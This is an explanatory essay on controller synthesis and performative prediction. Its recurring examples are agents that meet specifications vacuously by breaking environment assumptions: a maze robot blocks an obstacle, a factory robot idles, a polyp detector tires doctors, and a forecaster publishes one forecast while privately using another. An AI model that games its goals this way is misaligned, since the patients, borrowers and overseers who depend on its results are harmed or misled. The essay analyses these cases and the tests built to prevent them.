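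A controller may be able to break an assumption without interfering with anything. *Finite LTL Synthesis with Environment Assumptions and Quality Measures* (Camacho, Bienvenu and McIlraith, 2018) specifies a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean a living room and a bedroom, but must not vacuum a room while the cat is in it. Because the cat might sit in a dirty room forever, the paper adds the assumption that the cat eventually leaves each room. In this version of synthesis, runs are finite and the robot decides when to end them, so it can stop at the first step. The cat has then had no time to leave its room, so the assumption is false for that run and the robot has met its specification with both rooms still dirty. The paper fixes this by judging the assumption over an endless run, even if the robot stops early.

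Engineers could rewrite the door assumption to let the door stay shut while the robot is standing beside it, but Ehlers and colleagues point out that such loopholes can be numerous and hard to find. They could also drop the assumption, but that would make the patrol impossible again.

Bloem and colleagues discuss another option, a score matrix that gives 2 instead of 1 whenever Gua is true. In the original request example, this favours the prompt controller, which makes Gua true in every case. In the maze, however, a tool that compares strategies by their worst results still ranks taking turns no higher than blocking the obstacle. A robot that takes turns scores 2 if the obstacle keeps moving. If the obstacle stays in the middle forever, Ass and Gua both fail and the robot scores 1, the same as for blocking the obstacle.

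The problem still occurs in *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026), which uses slugs to build supervisors for robots, including a small quadcopter. These supervisors decide what to do next when an action succeeds or fails. One way of writing the assumption that a retried action will eventually succeed produced realizable specifications, but some of the resulting controllers could enter cycles from which they could not reach the goal. Conner and colleagues now check every controller for such cycles before using it on a robot.

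### Entailment and implication

Jackson insisted that E, S ⊢ R is an entailment, not an implication. He objected that E and S were supposed to be enough, and that the implication E ∧ S ⇒ R, unless it was true by logic alone, would be a further assertion about the environment. He wasn't thinking of controllers that exploit loopholes.

The distinction between implication and entailment also matters in synthesis. An implication such as Ass → Gua is true or false of each run, so a controller can make it true by what it does, but an entailment is a relation between statements that nothing in a run can alter. An engineer who relies on an entailment must also claim, separately, that E is true. If E turns out to be false, the entailment still holds, but the engineer has lost the reason for expecting R and will regard this as a failure. A synthesis tool receives the assumptions and guarantees in a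 single formula, with no separate claim that the assumptions are true, so an optimiser working on that formula can satisfy it by making E false.

In the polyp example, the implication would be: "If the doctor finds at least half of the polyps that the tool misses, the doctor finds at least 90% of all polyps in view." Suppose the tool marks every faint suspicion, which tires the doctor, who then finds only 25% of the polyps the tool misses. The "if" part is false, so the implication is true and the tool has met its specification. In Jackson's argument, E3 has failed, so nobody can conclude that R holds.

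Even an assumption that describes a law of nature can fail this way in a model. Camacho and colleagues describe a careless planning model whose assumptions state what will be true after each action. An agent in the model can perform two actions with contradictory effects at the same time. The environment cannot make both effects true, so the assumptions fail and the agent wins. No real robot could do this, and an engineer who treated the effects as given would immediately see that the model was wrong.

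Replacing → with ⊢ alone does not remove the loophole. If S is "never issue a grant", it contradicts the two assumptions taken together. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including the guarantee, so E, S ⊢ R also holds for the silent controller. Van Lamsweerde's condition that E and S be consistent rules out this controller, but it requires only one possible run in which both are true. A controller that grants promptly if the first request comes at step 1, and otherwise never grants anything, would pass. One stricter test, already in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008), requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the controller does.

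These examples show what a formula permits, but they don't predict what a given AI system will do. The prompt controller and the silent one both satisfy the original request formula under the ordinary reading, and which one a tool returns depends on how it searches. An agent that learns from rewards may never discover a strategy like the one in the maze, or may be unable to carry it out. If its reward depends only on the result, as profit does for a pricing program, it gains nothing from making an assumption false unless that improves the result.

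The people who judge a system can make its requirement conditional again without writing a formula. Suppose a hospital rates an agent by the share of polyps found, but excludes any month in which the doctors' own detection fell below standard, because it seems unfair to blame the agent for careless doctors. An agent that could tire the doctors could then keep a bad month from counting.

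## Formal tests for assumptions the agent cannot defeat

A controller can exploit this kind of loophole only if the specification contains an assumption it can break. Computer scientists have therefore looked for a rule about which statements may serve as assumptions. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a statement may count as an assumption only if the environment can keep it true whatever the agent does. This rule closely matches the any-behaviour reading of Jackson's definition.

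### One environment strategy against every agent

Aminof and colleagues treat the agent and its environment as players in a game, as in reactive synthesis. The environment moves first in each round. A strategy is a rule that fixes a player's next move after every possible history. Once both players have a strategy, only one run of the game is possible.

An assumption, written ω, is environment-realizable if

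∃σ_env ∀σ_ag: the run of σ_ag against σ_env satisfies ω

In words, there is an environment strategy σ_env such that, for every agent strategy σ_ag, the run that the two produce makes ω true.

The paper's example is a robot moving around a building. "If the robot is in Room 1 and performs the action Move, then at the next step it is in Room 1 or Room 4" passes the test, because the environment determines where the robot ends up and can always choose one of those two rooms. "The robot eventually performs Move" fails, because the agent chooses its own actions and no environment strategy can force it to perform Move.

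Assumptions that pass the test separately can fail it together. Suppose the robot starts in Room 1, and the engineers assume that it eventually reaches Room 4. This passes as long as nothing else restricts the robot's position. They also assume that a robot that doesn't move stays where it is, which passes too. But if the agent never moves, the two assumptions can't both hold, just as the two assumptions about requests couldn't both hold when the controller never issued a grant. Engineers therefore have to test E as a whole. Aminof and colleagues require a single environment strategy that enforces both the new assumption and the physical model.

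If an assumption fails the test, meaning that no environment strategy can guarantee it, then some agent strategy breaks it in every possible environment. This follows because the mathematician Donald Martin proved that one of the two players in games of this kind always has a winning strategy.

Passing the test shows only that some environment could keep the assumption true. The system may be installed in one that doesn't. For example, "The doctor looks at every marked spot" passes because a doctor could always do so, but someone still has to find out whether the doctors at a particular hospital do.

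### Reaching a goal under an assumption

Aminof and colleagues use this definition to say that an agent's strategy reaches a goal under an assumption if it reaches the goal against every environment strategy that enforces the assumption. This is not quite the same as requiring "if the assumption holds, then the goal holds" to be true on every run.

A one-round example in the paper shows the difference. First the environment either does y or doesn't, and then the agent either does x or doesn't. The assumption is that if the environment does y, the agent does x, and the goal is that if the environment does y, the agent does not do x.

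The environment can't control x, so it can guarantee the assumption only by not doing y. The goal then holds automatically, so every agent strategy achieves it under the assumption, including always doing x. But always doing x does not make the implication true on every run, because if the environment does y, the agent's x makes the assumption true and the goal false.

In that last run, the assumption came true only because the agent happened to do x. Aminof and colleagues therefore consider the implication too pessimistic, since it makes the agent prepare for an environment whose behavior somehow depends on the agent's future actions.

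They nevertheless prove that the two definitions agree on whether a solution exists. If ω is environment-realizable, then some agent strategy makes the implication true on every run if and only if some agent strategy reaches the goal under ω. The proof has two halves:

- Suppose an agent strategy makes the implication true on every run. An environment strategy that enforces ω makes ω true on every run. When the two meet, both the implication and ω are true, so the goal is too.
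- Suppose no agent strategy makes the implication true on every run. By Martin's theorem, the environment then has a strategy that always makes ω true and the goal false. This strategy enforces ω, so the agent has to reckon with it, and it defeats every agent strategy.

Engineers can therefore check the assumption first and then give the ordinary implication to an existing synthesis tool. In any environment that enforces the assumption, the resulting controller must reach the goal, because it cannot make the assumption false.

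For assumptions in linear temporal logic, the check is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time grows roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and about 18 billion billion when n is 6. But synthesis from such formulas has the same worst-case complexity, so adding the check does not make a feasible problem infeasible.

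### Assumptions that depend on the agent's help

Environment-realizability covers only environments that follow an enforcing strategy from the start. For example, a clerk keeps a ledger that an agent may inspect, and the engineers assume that if the agent ever inspects it, the clerk makes an entry every day. The clerk can guarantee this by making an entry every day, so the assumption passes the test.

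Suppose the clerk misses a day. The assumption can still come true only if the agent never inspects the ledger. The agent could therefore escape its obligations by inspecting the ledger, which would make the assumption false.

In *Proper Linear-time Specifications of Environment Behaviors in Nondeterministic Planning and Reactive Synthesis* (2024), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues call a history pending if the environment can no longer guarantee the assumption but some continuation would still satisfy it. Their stricter test accepts an assumption only if no history is pending. If an assumption fails, an algorithm can reduce it to its core, the set of runs compatible with some strategy that enforces the assumption. The core of the ledger assumption is that the clerk makes an entry every day. The stricter test is also 2EXPTIME-complete, and two assumptions that each pass it can fail when combined.

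Brenguier (2018), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, gives a similar test from the controller's side. An assumption is ensurable if, after every history that leaves it possible, the environment has a strategy that guarantees it. An assumption forbids a controller strategy if, after some history that leaves the assumption possible, following the strategy is certain to make it false. Brenguier proves that the ensurable assumptions are exactly those that forbid no controller strategy. The theorem covers every assumption that a finite automaton can express, including all those written in linear temporal logic. If such an assumption is not ensurable, some controller has an opportunity to satisfy its specification vacuously by making the assumption false.

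The agreement between the two definitions of success also depends on the agent seeing what the environment does. An example in the 2024 paper amounts to guessing a coin. The environment puts the coin down, and the agent then calls heads or tails without seeing it. The goal is a correct call, and the assumption is that either the coin shows heads or the call is wrong.

The environment's choice cannot depend on the call, so the environment can guarantee this assumption only by choosing heads. An agent that reasons about environment strategies can work this out and call heads. But no call makes the implication true on every run. If the agent calls heads, the coin may show tails, and if it calls tails, the coin may show heads. In both cases the assumption is true and the goal is false. A tool that uses the implication would therefore report that the problem has no solution.

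### Three controllers for one specification

In *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2010) start from Jackson's model and describe the environment as a set of states, with events that lead from one to another.

In one of their examples, a small environment, the engineers assume that an event a, which the controller does not control, keeps happening forever. The controller must perform two actions, g1 and g2, again and again. It first chooses between actions c1 and c3. After c1, a can keep happening while the controller alternates between g1 and g2. After c3, no continuation satisfies both the assumption and the requirement. The event a can still recur if the controller keeps repeating c3, but then the controller never meets the requirement.

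D'Ippolito and colleagues compare three controllers, all of which satisfy the specification:

| Controller | First action | Best-effort? | Assumption-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Always c3, and then nothing that would let a happen | No | No |
| C2 | Always c1 | Yes | Yes |
| C3 | Either c1 or c3 | Yes | No |

A controller is best-effort if it never rules out the assumption at a point where another valid controller could have kept it possible. C1 is not best-effort because, from the start, it is certain to choose c3 and prevent a, while C2 leaves the assumption possible. C3 is best-effort because once it has taken c3, every valid controller has to stop a from recurring, or the assumption would hold and the goals would fail.

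A controller is assumption-preserving if it never rules out the assumption at a point where any course of events in the environment could still have satisfied it without breaking a safety requirement. C3 fails this test. After c3, endless repetition of c3 would have let a recur, and C3 does not allow that. Only C2 passes. (One sentence of the paper says that C2 fails, but the argument around it shows that this is a misprint for C1.)

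Every assumption-preserving controller is also best-effort, but C3 shows that the reverse is false. Best-effort is a weak standard for an agent that chooses its own actions, because it allows a controller to enter a position where it can win only by breaking the assumption.

Both definitions apply to a finished controller. D'Ippolito and colleagues also give a test, called assumption compatibility, that engineers can use before they build one. The engineers replace the controller's goal with an impossible one and run the synthesis tool. A controller can then meet the specification only by making the assumption false. If the tool finds no such controller from any state of the environment, the assumption is compatible with the environment, and every valid controller for the original goal is both best-effort and assumption-preserving.

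The test covers only controllers that obey the safety requirements, so engineers can protect an assumption by forbidding the actions that would break it. For example, a specification for the polyp detector might forbid constant marking.

In *Synthesizing nonanomalous event-based controllers for liveness goals*, D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues (2013) recommend compatibility as a guideline for engineers who write assumptions. The tool does not require compatibility and will build a controller even for an incompatible assumption. For the restricted class of specifications in the paper, both the compatibility test and the synthesis take polynomial time.

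### A factory robot that does nothing

The 2010 paper's main example, a factory production cell, shows how easily engineers can write an incompatible assumption. A robot arm takes raw products from an in tray, carries them between an oven, a drill and a press, and puts finished products on an out tray. Type A products need the oven, drill and press in that order, and type B products need the drill, press and oven in that order. The drill and press must never run at the same time. The factory must also keep producing both types, so the arm may not postpone either forever.

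No controller can meet these requirements if raw products stop arriving, so D'Ippolito and colleagues add the assumption that products of both types keep appearing on the in tray. Their tool then finds a controller in 3 seconds. The environment model has more than 2,000 states. The controller has more than 1,000, partly because it has to store which type of product it has kept waiting.

But a robot that does nothing would also satisfy the specification. The engineers kept the model finite by giving it a fixed number of products. After the robot finishes a product, that product becomes raw again and can reappear on the in tray. If the robot never moves, each product arrives at most once, and the in tray eventually receives nothing more. The assumption is then false, so the specification requires nothing of the robot.

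D'Ippolito and colleagues suggest assuming instead that whenever the robot puts a product on the out tray, the environment eventually puts that product back on the in tray. The environment can satisfy this assumption whatever the robot does. If the robot does nothing, the assumption is trivially true, so staying idle does not release the robot from its requirement to produce. The engineers would also need to ensure that every product arrives a first time, since the new assumption covers only later arrivals.

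In a real factory, suppliers deliver the raw products, and an idle robot would not stop them. The robot could break the old assumption only because of a shortcut in the model. The compatibility test would have exposed the problem, but engineers would have had to compare the model with the factory to find the cause.

### Restricting the controller instead

Some useful assumptions fail all of these tests. In the maze example, the robot has no guarantee of getting through without the assumption that the obstacle keeps visiting its two corners, but the robot can make that assumption false by parking in a corner.

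Majumdar and colleagues therefore keep the assumption and require the controller to be non-conflicting. This means that after every history the controller allows, the environment still has some continuation that satisfies all its liveness assumptions. Parking in the corner violates this requirement, and taking turns in the passage satisfies it.

Engineers cannot add this rule to the specification as another guarantee, because a guarantee is true or false of a single run, and a single run does not show what else the environment could have done. If the obstacle in the maze never visits its corner during a run, the robot may have blocked it, or it may have been able to get there and not gone. Majumdar and colleagues therefore had to write a new synthesis algorithm that looks only for non-conflicting strategies.

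The experiments compared the standard algorithm with the new one on mazes of five sizes. The standard algorithm blocked the obstacle in every maze. For a maze 3 cells wide and 20 high, it found a blocking strategy with 64 states in 21 seconds, while the new algorithm found a non-conflicting strategy with 5,799 states in 201 seconds. The new algorithm was about ten times slower overall, though in theory its running time grows at the same rate.

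Majumdar and colleagues then let the obstacle jump over the robot, so the robot could not block it. In the same maze, the standard algorithm needed 3,926 states and the new one 6,000. Most of the original difference in size apparently arose because parking in a corner requires very little planning.

A non-conflicting controller may still make it hard for the environment to satisfy its assumption, because the controller has to leave only one way of doing so. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that has to return to the lower left corner to recharge its battery before it can go to the upper right. The robot's strategy may leave the upper right free but block the way back to the lower left. The obstacle can still formally satisfy the assumption, but its battery will run out.

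A GR(1) specification is usually called well-separated if it does not permit vacuous satisfaction. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the term in 2010. Non-well-separation is common, and researchers found it often in a set of 79 specifications. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, offer quick ways to detect it. They also synthesize "kind" controllers, which never prevent the environment from satisfying any assumption, even where the specification permits this.

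A tool can also work out the assumptions. Nayak (2026), in *Permissive Assumptions in Logical Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, requires them to be sufficient for the controller to win, impossible for the controller to falsify, and permissive enough to allow every kind of cooperation that would let the controller succeed. Nayak's algorithm expresses them as simple rules about the environment's moves, such as never making a certain move or making it only finitely often. The algorithm runs in polynomial time on a parity game, a standard format for synthesis problems, but translating a temporal-logic formula into that format can take a great deal of computation.

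The tests differ mainly in whether they judge an assumption or a controller:

| Test | What it judges | What passing guarantees | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-realizability | The assumption, from the start of a run | Some environment can keep the assumption true against every agent | 2EXPTIME-complete for linear temporal logic |
| No pending histories | The assumption, after every history | No agent can spoil the assumption while it is still possible | 2EXPTIME-complete for linear temporal logic |
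| Assumption compatibility | The assumption together with a model of the environment, from every state | Every valid controller is best-effort and assumption-preserving | Polynomial for the restricted specifications of the 2010 paper |
| Best-effort | A controller, compared with other valid controllers | It rules out the assumption only where every valid controller would have to | No extra cost if the assumption is compatible |
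| Assumption-preserving | A controller, compared with everything the environment allows | It never rules out an assumption that was still possible | No extra cost if the assumption is compatible |
| Non-conflicting | A controller, after every history it allows | The environment always has some way left to satisfy its liveness assumptions | About ten times slower than ordinary GR(1) synthesis on the mazes |
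| Well-separation | A GR(1) specification | The controller cannot escape its guarantees by blocking the assumptions | Quick heuristics detect many failures |

### The list of actions has to be complete

In all these tests, "whatever the agent does" covers only the actions in the model. D'Ippolito and colleagues show how much a single missing action can matter. In their second case study, a house has collapsed and people are trapped in the north room. A robot has to fetch aid packages from the south side and carry them through a door that only the trapped people can open. Loading a package may fail, so the engineers assume that if the robot tries to load a package, it eventually succeeds.

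This assumption is compatible with the environment because the model does not let the robot leave the loading position until it has a package. After a failed attempt, the robot can only try again, and the environment can let a later attempt succeed. Suppose the house, the door and the packages stayed the same, but the robot could also drive away after a failure. It could then try once, fail and leave. No success would follow, so the assumption would be false and the robot would no longer have to deliver anything.

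An assumption can sometimes be worded so that the extra action does not defeat it. Aminof and colleagues accept the fairness assumption that if the agent takes an action infinitely often in the same state, each of the action's possible effects occurs infinitely often. The environment can guarantee this by cycling through the effects. A robot that gives up after one attempt does not make the assumption false, because the assumption applies only to actions repeated infinitely often.

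No wording helps with actions the model leaves out. Aminof and colleagues point out that no environment strategy can force an agent to stick to the actions the model makes available, so their description of the physical world holds only while the agent does so. After an unavailable action, the environment may do anything, and the agent's designers can no longer rely on the model's predictions. Engineers can check a factory arm's short list of actions against its motors, but nobody can write such a list for an agent that writes and runs its own programs. This limits what a proof about such an agent can establish.

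### Assumptions about people

These tests can be too easy to pass when an assumption concerns people's habits. Brenguier proves that an assumption about the environment's behaviour alone is always ensurable if at least one course of behaviour satisfies it, because the environment can follow that course and ignore the agent. Nayak mentions the assumption that human workers will stay out of a robot's workspace while the robot is operating. As a statement about the workers alone, this assumption passes because workers could conceivably always stay out. E3 in the polyp example, that the doctor finds at least half of the polyps the tool misses, passes for the same reason.

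These results assume that the environment can behave in any way. A real doctor's behavior is more limited, so the engineers have to add what they know about doctors to the model. Suppose they add that after a month of constant false alarms, the doctor finds only 25% of the polyps that the tool misses. This fact and E3 are each environment-realizable alone but not together, because an agent that marks every faint suspicion for a month leaves the environment unable to satisfy both.

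A less accurate model of the doctor would thus have given a better result. If the engineers don't know that false alarms tire doctors, or leave this out of the model, E3 passes and the test doesn't reveal the omission.

Other assumptions about people fail for the same reason once the model includes how people react. The assumption that pedestrians rarely step in front of automated taxis fails if people in the model grow bolder when the taxis always stop. The assumption that a petrol station's price cut draws customers before its rivals respond fails if the agent also sets the rivals' prices and can match every cut at once.

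Human cooperation can remain useful even when nobody can guarantee it. Nayak describes a robot that adapts to what a person is doing and asks for help only when it cannot make progress otherwise. The robot still depends on the person to help when asked, but it doesn't have to assume that the person will always behave in one particular way.

In the polyp example, the engineers could forbid constant marking, and E3 would then pass again. To let the agent choose how it marks the screen, they have to replace E3 with a statement of how many polyps the doctor will find under each way of marking.

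## Facts that respond to the machine's behaviour

E3 gives a single number for something that depends on the machine. Engineers can repair it by restating the fact in the form "if the machine does this, the world becomes that". A set of such statements covering everything the machine might do is a response model. The polyp detector's response model might include the statements that the doctor finds 50% of the unmarked polyps under cautious marking and 25% under constant marking. Both statements can be true at once, and they stay true when the detector switches between the two ways of marking.

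Engineers can then judge each behaviour by its result. Suppose cautious marking covers 80% of the polyps in view, constant marking covers 90%, and the doctor looks at every mark. Cautious marking gives a total of 90%, as before. Constant marking gives 92.5%, which is 90% plus a quarter of the remaining 10%, so it meets the requirement even though it makes E3 false. If constant marking covered only 84% of polyps, the total would be 88% and the requirement would fail. Breaking an assumption gives the machine no advantage here, because it must still meet the requirement when the doctor's attention drops.

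### Predictions that change what they predict

The best-developed theory of response models concerns programs that make predictions. These programs usually learn from past examples, on the assumption that future cases will come from the same source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

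*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the debate over forecasts that affect what they predict to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because a published forecast would change the economy. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still be accurate. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. A forecast of 0 cannot be too high and a forecast of 1 cannot be too low, so some forecast from 0 to 1 must equal the outcome it causes.

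Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to models that learn. The symbol θ stands for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of data that results when people start using the model with parameters θ. It is a response model in which the machine's only action is to make predictions. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures the model's error on a single case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

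PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here E[…] means an average, not the domain assumptions. θ appears twice because it determines both the predictions and the data used to test them.

A performatively stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so its owners could retrain it on those data and get the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, where each model's risk is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

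### A forecast of hospital stays

An invented example shows how the two can differ. A hospital program forecasts how many days patients with a certain illness will stay, and gives the same forecast, θ, for all of them. Staff plan discharges around the forecast, so a longer forecast leads to longer stays. The average stay is 10 + 0.5θ days.

The loss is the square of the difference between the forecast and the actual stay. On any fixed set of records, the forecast with the lowest average loss is the average stay, so retraining replaces the old forecast with the latest average. Suppose the program starts with a forecast of 0. Patients stay 10 days on average, and the retrained program forecasts 10. Staff adjust their plans, the average rises to 15, and further rounds give 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375. The forecast approaches 20, and its distance from 20 halves each time. A forecast of 20 is stable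 because it leads to an average stay of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 days.

If staff reacted more strongly, so that the average stay was 10 + θ, retraining would give forecasts of 0, 10, 20, 30 and so on without end. No forecast could be stable, since the average would always be 10 days longer than the forecast. If the average were 10 + 1.5θ, the forecasts would be 0, 10, 25 and 47.5. That equation has a stable point at −20, but retraining moves the forecast away from it. If staff instead responded to long forecasts by freeing beds, so that the average was 10 − θ, the forecast would alternate between 0 and 10 forever.

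Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for retraining to settle:

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters, θ, change by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance the data must shift to turn one into the other. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. A one-unit change in θ therefore moves the best model for the resulting data by at most εβ/γ. When εβ/γ is less than 1, every round of retraining brings the model closer to a single stable point.

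For squared error, β equals γ, so ε must be below 1. The hospital example, with a coefficient of 0.5, meets this condition. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the condition cannot be relaxed in general, using an example much like the hospital in which the outcome is 1 + εθ.

They also simulated retraining on the real credit records of 18,357 people. Three of the ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, shifted according to a formula for how applicants would react to the bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the reaction was weak and failed to settle when it was strong. Because the reactions were simulated, the results test the theory's predictions but don't show how strongly actual borrowers respond.

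### Making the world easier to predict

Suppose that long forecasts also make hospital stays more alike, because staff keep nearly everybody until about the planned date. Let the variance of the stays, which is their average squared distance from the mean, be 64 − 2θ for forecasts up to 32 days. The performative risk is this variance plus the square of the gap between the forecast and the average stay:

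| Forecast θ | Average stay | Variance | Squared gap | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 64 | 100 | 164 |
| 10 | 15 | 44 | 25 | 69 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 24 | 22 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Retraining still leads to a forecast of 20 days, because it depends only on the average stay. But the optimal forecast is 24 days, which is two days longer than the average stay it produces. It has a lower risk than the accurate forecast of 20 because it keeps patients in hospital two days longer, which makes their stays more uniform. If the hospital then retrained the program, the forecast would drop to 22 and continue back towards 20.

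Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate a model's performance into learning, which means fitting the current data, and steering, which means moving the data to where errors are smaller. On the data that a forecast of 20 produces, changing the forecast to 24 would raise the risk from 24 to 40, an increase of 16 due to worse learning. Once staff react to the new forecast, the risk falls from 40 to 20, so the gain from steering is larger than the loss from learning.

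The same thing happens in published examples that nobody designed to show a harmful result. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues to a bank with two groups of borrowers. When the baseline gap in repayment and the reaction strength are both 0.2, the stable model correctly predicts that 75% of one group and 25% of the other will repay. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, and actual repayment becomes about 77% and 23%. A bank that required only low prediction error would prefer the optimal model, because exaggerating the difference between the groups makes the stronger group's repayment and the weaker group's default more certain.

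Stable models can also cause harm that does not show up in their data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes hospital models that predict death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the predicted risk is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will be recorded as correct. Conversely, if a model predicts readmission and staff respond with extra care that keeps the patient well, the useful warning will be recorded as a mistake.

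Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, and that an efficient method can do this. He also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The proof answers Morgenstern, but it is little help to an engineer whose requirement is about patients, because a machine can achieve accuracy, like profit in the petrol station case, by changing conditions that people took for granted.

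Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out that people react to the model they are shown, so the distribution map need not depend on the model the owner actually uses. If the hospital program published a forecast of 30, patients would stay 25 days on average, with a variance of only 4. The program could then privately forecast 25 and achieve a risk of 4, compared with the 20 it could reach if it used the forecast it published. Engineers who write a response model therefore have to include what people are told about the machine.

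Hardt and Mendler-Dünner express the limit on steering through a firm's performative power, which is the largest average change the firm could cause in people's data by any action open to it. Under certain conditions on the loss, the benefit of steering is at most proportional to this power. If staff ignored the hospital program, for example, the program could not change patients' stays and could only fit its predictions to them. In one simple model, even two competing firms have no performative power if their services are interchangeable, because people can leave either one. Designers could apply the same idea to an agent by reducing how much its actions can change the people whose behaviour appears in E.

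### How anyone learns a response model

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) classifies problems in the field by how much a model's owner knows about the distribution map. An owner who can simulate people's reactions can test models without exposing anybody to them. More often, the owner sees only the data that follow each release. The owner can use these data to check that a model is stable, by retraining it and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, the owner would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

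Much of the research is about stable points, perhaps because they are easier to find. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that all earlier convergence results assumed that the data respond smoothly to changes in the model. They derive stability from no-regret learning, in which a program's total loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. This extends the theory of stable models, but we can still learn little about other hospital forecasts from a stable one.

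Suppose the hospital has used a forecast θ of 20 days for years and stays have averaged 20 days. This fits an average stay of 10 + 0.5θ, 5 + 0.75θ, or a constant 20 days regardless of the forecast. At a forecast of 10, these three response models give average stays of 15, 12.5 and 20 days. The hospital cannot tell which model is right without varying the forecast, however much data it collects at 20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that researchers can recover the effect of predictions if they record each prediction alongside the outcome and the predictions vary suitably, for example at random. However, some patients would then receive a forecast that nobody believed to be the best one.

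Outside events complicate the task further. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, separate the two influences by writing the data at time t as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

D(θ) is the part that reacts to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for unrelated reasons, and αₜ is the share of Pₜ. Retraining can then tolerate a stronger reaction. With a constant share α, the condition becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β).

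In the hospital with a coefficient of 1.5, repeated retraining made the forecast grow without limit. Suppose half of the patients are now in a ward where staff never see the forecast, and these patients stay 10 days on average. The overall average is then 10 + 0.75θ, and retraining settles at a forecast of 40 days. If the average stay in the ward without the forecast rises from 10 days to 12, the stable forecast rises from 40 to 44. Without feedback, the longer stays would raise the overall average by one day, but with feedback they raise it by four.

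Lee and Zrnic found a similar trade-off when they simulated retraining on credit data. A large unrelated part of the data helped when it stayed the same, because it kept the data as a whole steady. It hurt when it changed at random each round, because the stable point kept moving.

The formula treats the shares as given, so an investigator cannot use it to work out how much of an observed change the machine caused. The Polish colonoscopy study did not establish how much of the fall in unaided detection was due to the polyp detector, so a response model that attributed the whole fall to the detector might overstate how strongly doctors react to it.

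### The accelerator and the engine

Economists faced a version of this problem long before machine learning, because governments act on the economies they measure. Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) illustrates it with a car. Someone who tested the car on a flat, dry road could find a very accurate relation between the accelerator's position and the car's top speed. The relation would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it would not explain how the car works. It could also fail as soon as any part of the engine changed, although the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold.

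Haavelmo said that the relation between accelerator and speed has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. He defined a relation as more autonomous the larger the class of conceivable economic structures in which it holds. A relation derived by combining several others can be no more autonomous than any of them, and is usually less so.

This makes the any-behaviour reading of a domain assumption a matter of degree. "The doctor finds at least half of the unmarked polyps" depends on the doctor's eyesight, training, workload and trust in the tool, and a change in any of them can make it false. "The doctor cannot see a polyp outside the camera's view" depends on much less. Haavelmo also distinguished autonomy from how long a relation lasts. A fragile relation may hold for decades if nobody disturbs what it depends on, so a long record of success doesn't show that it would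 still hold if an agent changed those conditions.

### The Phillips curve

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticised the way economists were advising governments. Economists estimated equations for consumption, investment and wages from past data, then used them to predict the effects of new policies. But the equations summarised decisions that people had made under the old policies. People's best decisions depend on what they expect, so a change of policy that alters their expectations will alter the equations too.

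Lucas's best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had thought it meant that governments could get permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model, with output in place of unemployment, to show how the curve could appear in the data even if governments had no such choice.

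Suppliers in the model see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. When the price of bread rises unexpectedly, a baker cannot tell whether people want more bread, which would make extra baking worthwhile, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. The baker guesses that it is partly each, and bakes somewhat more. For the economy as a whole,

output above trend = kβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

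Here β measures how strongly suppliers respond when they believe their own goods have become relatively more valuable. The fraction k is the share of a surprising price rise that suppliers attribute to their own market. It equals τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level.

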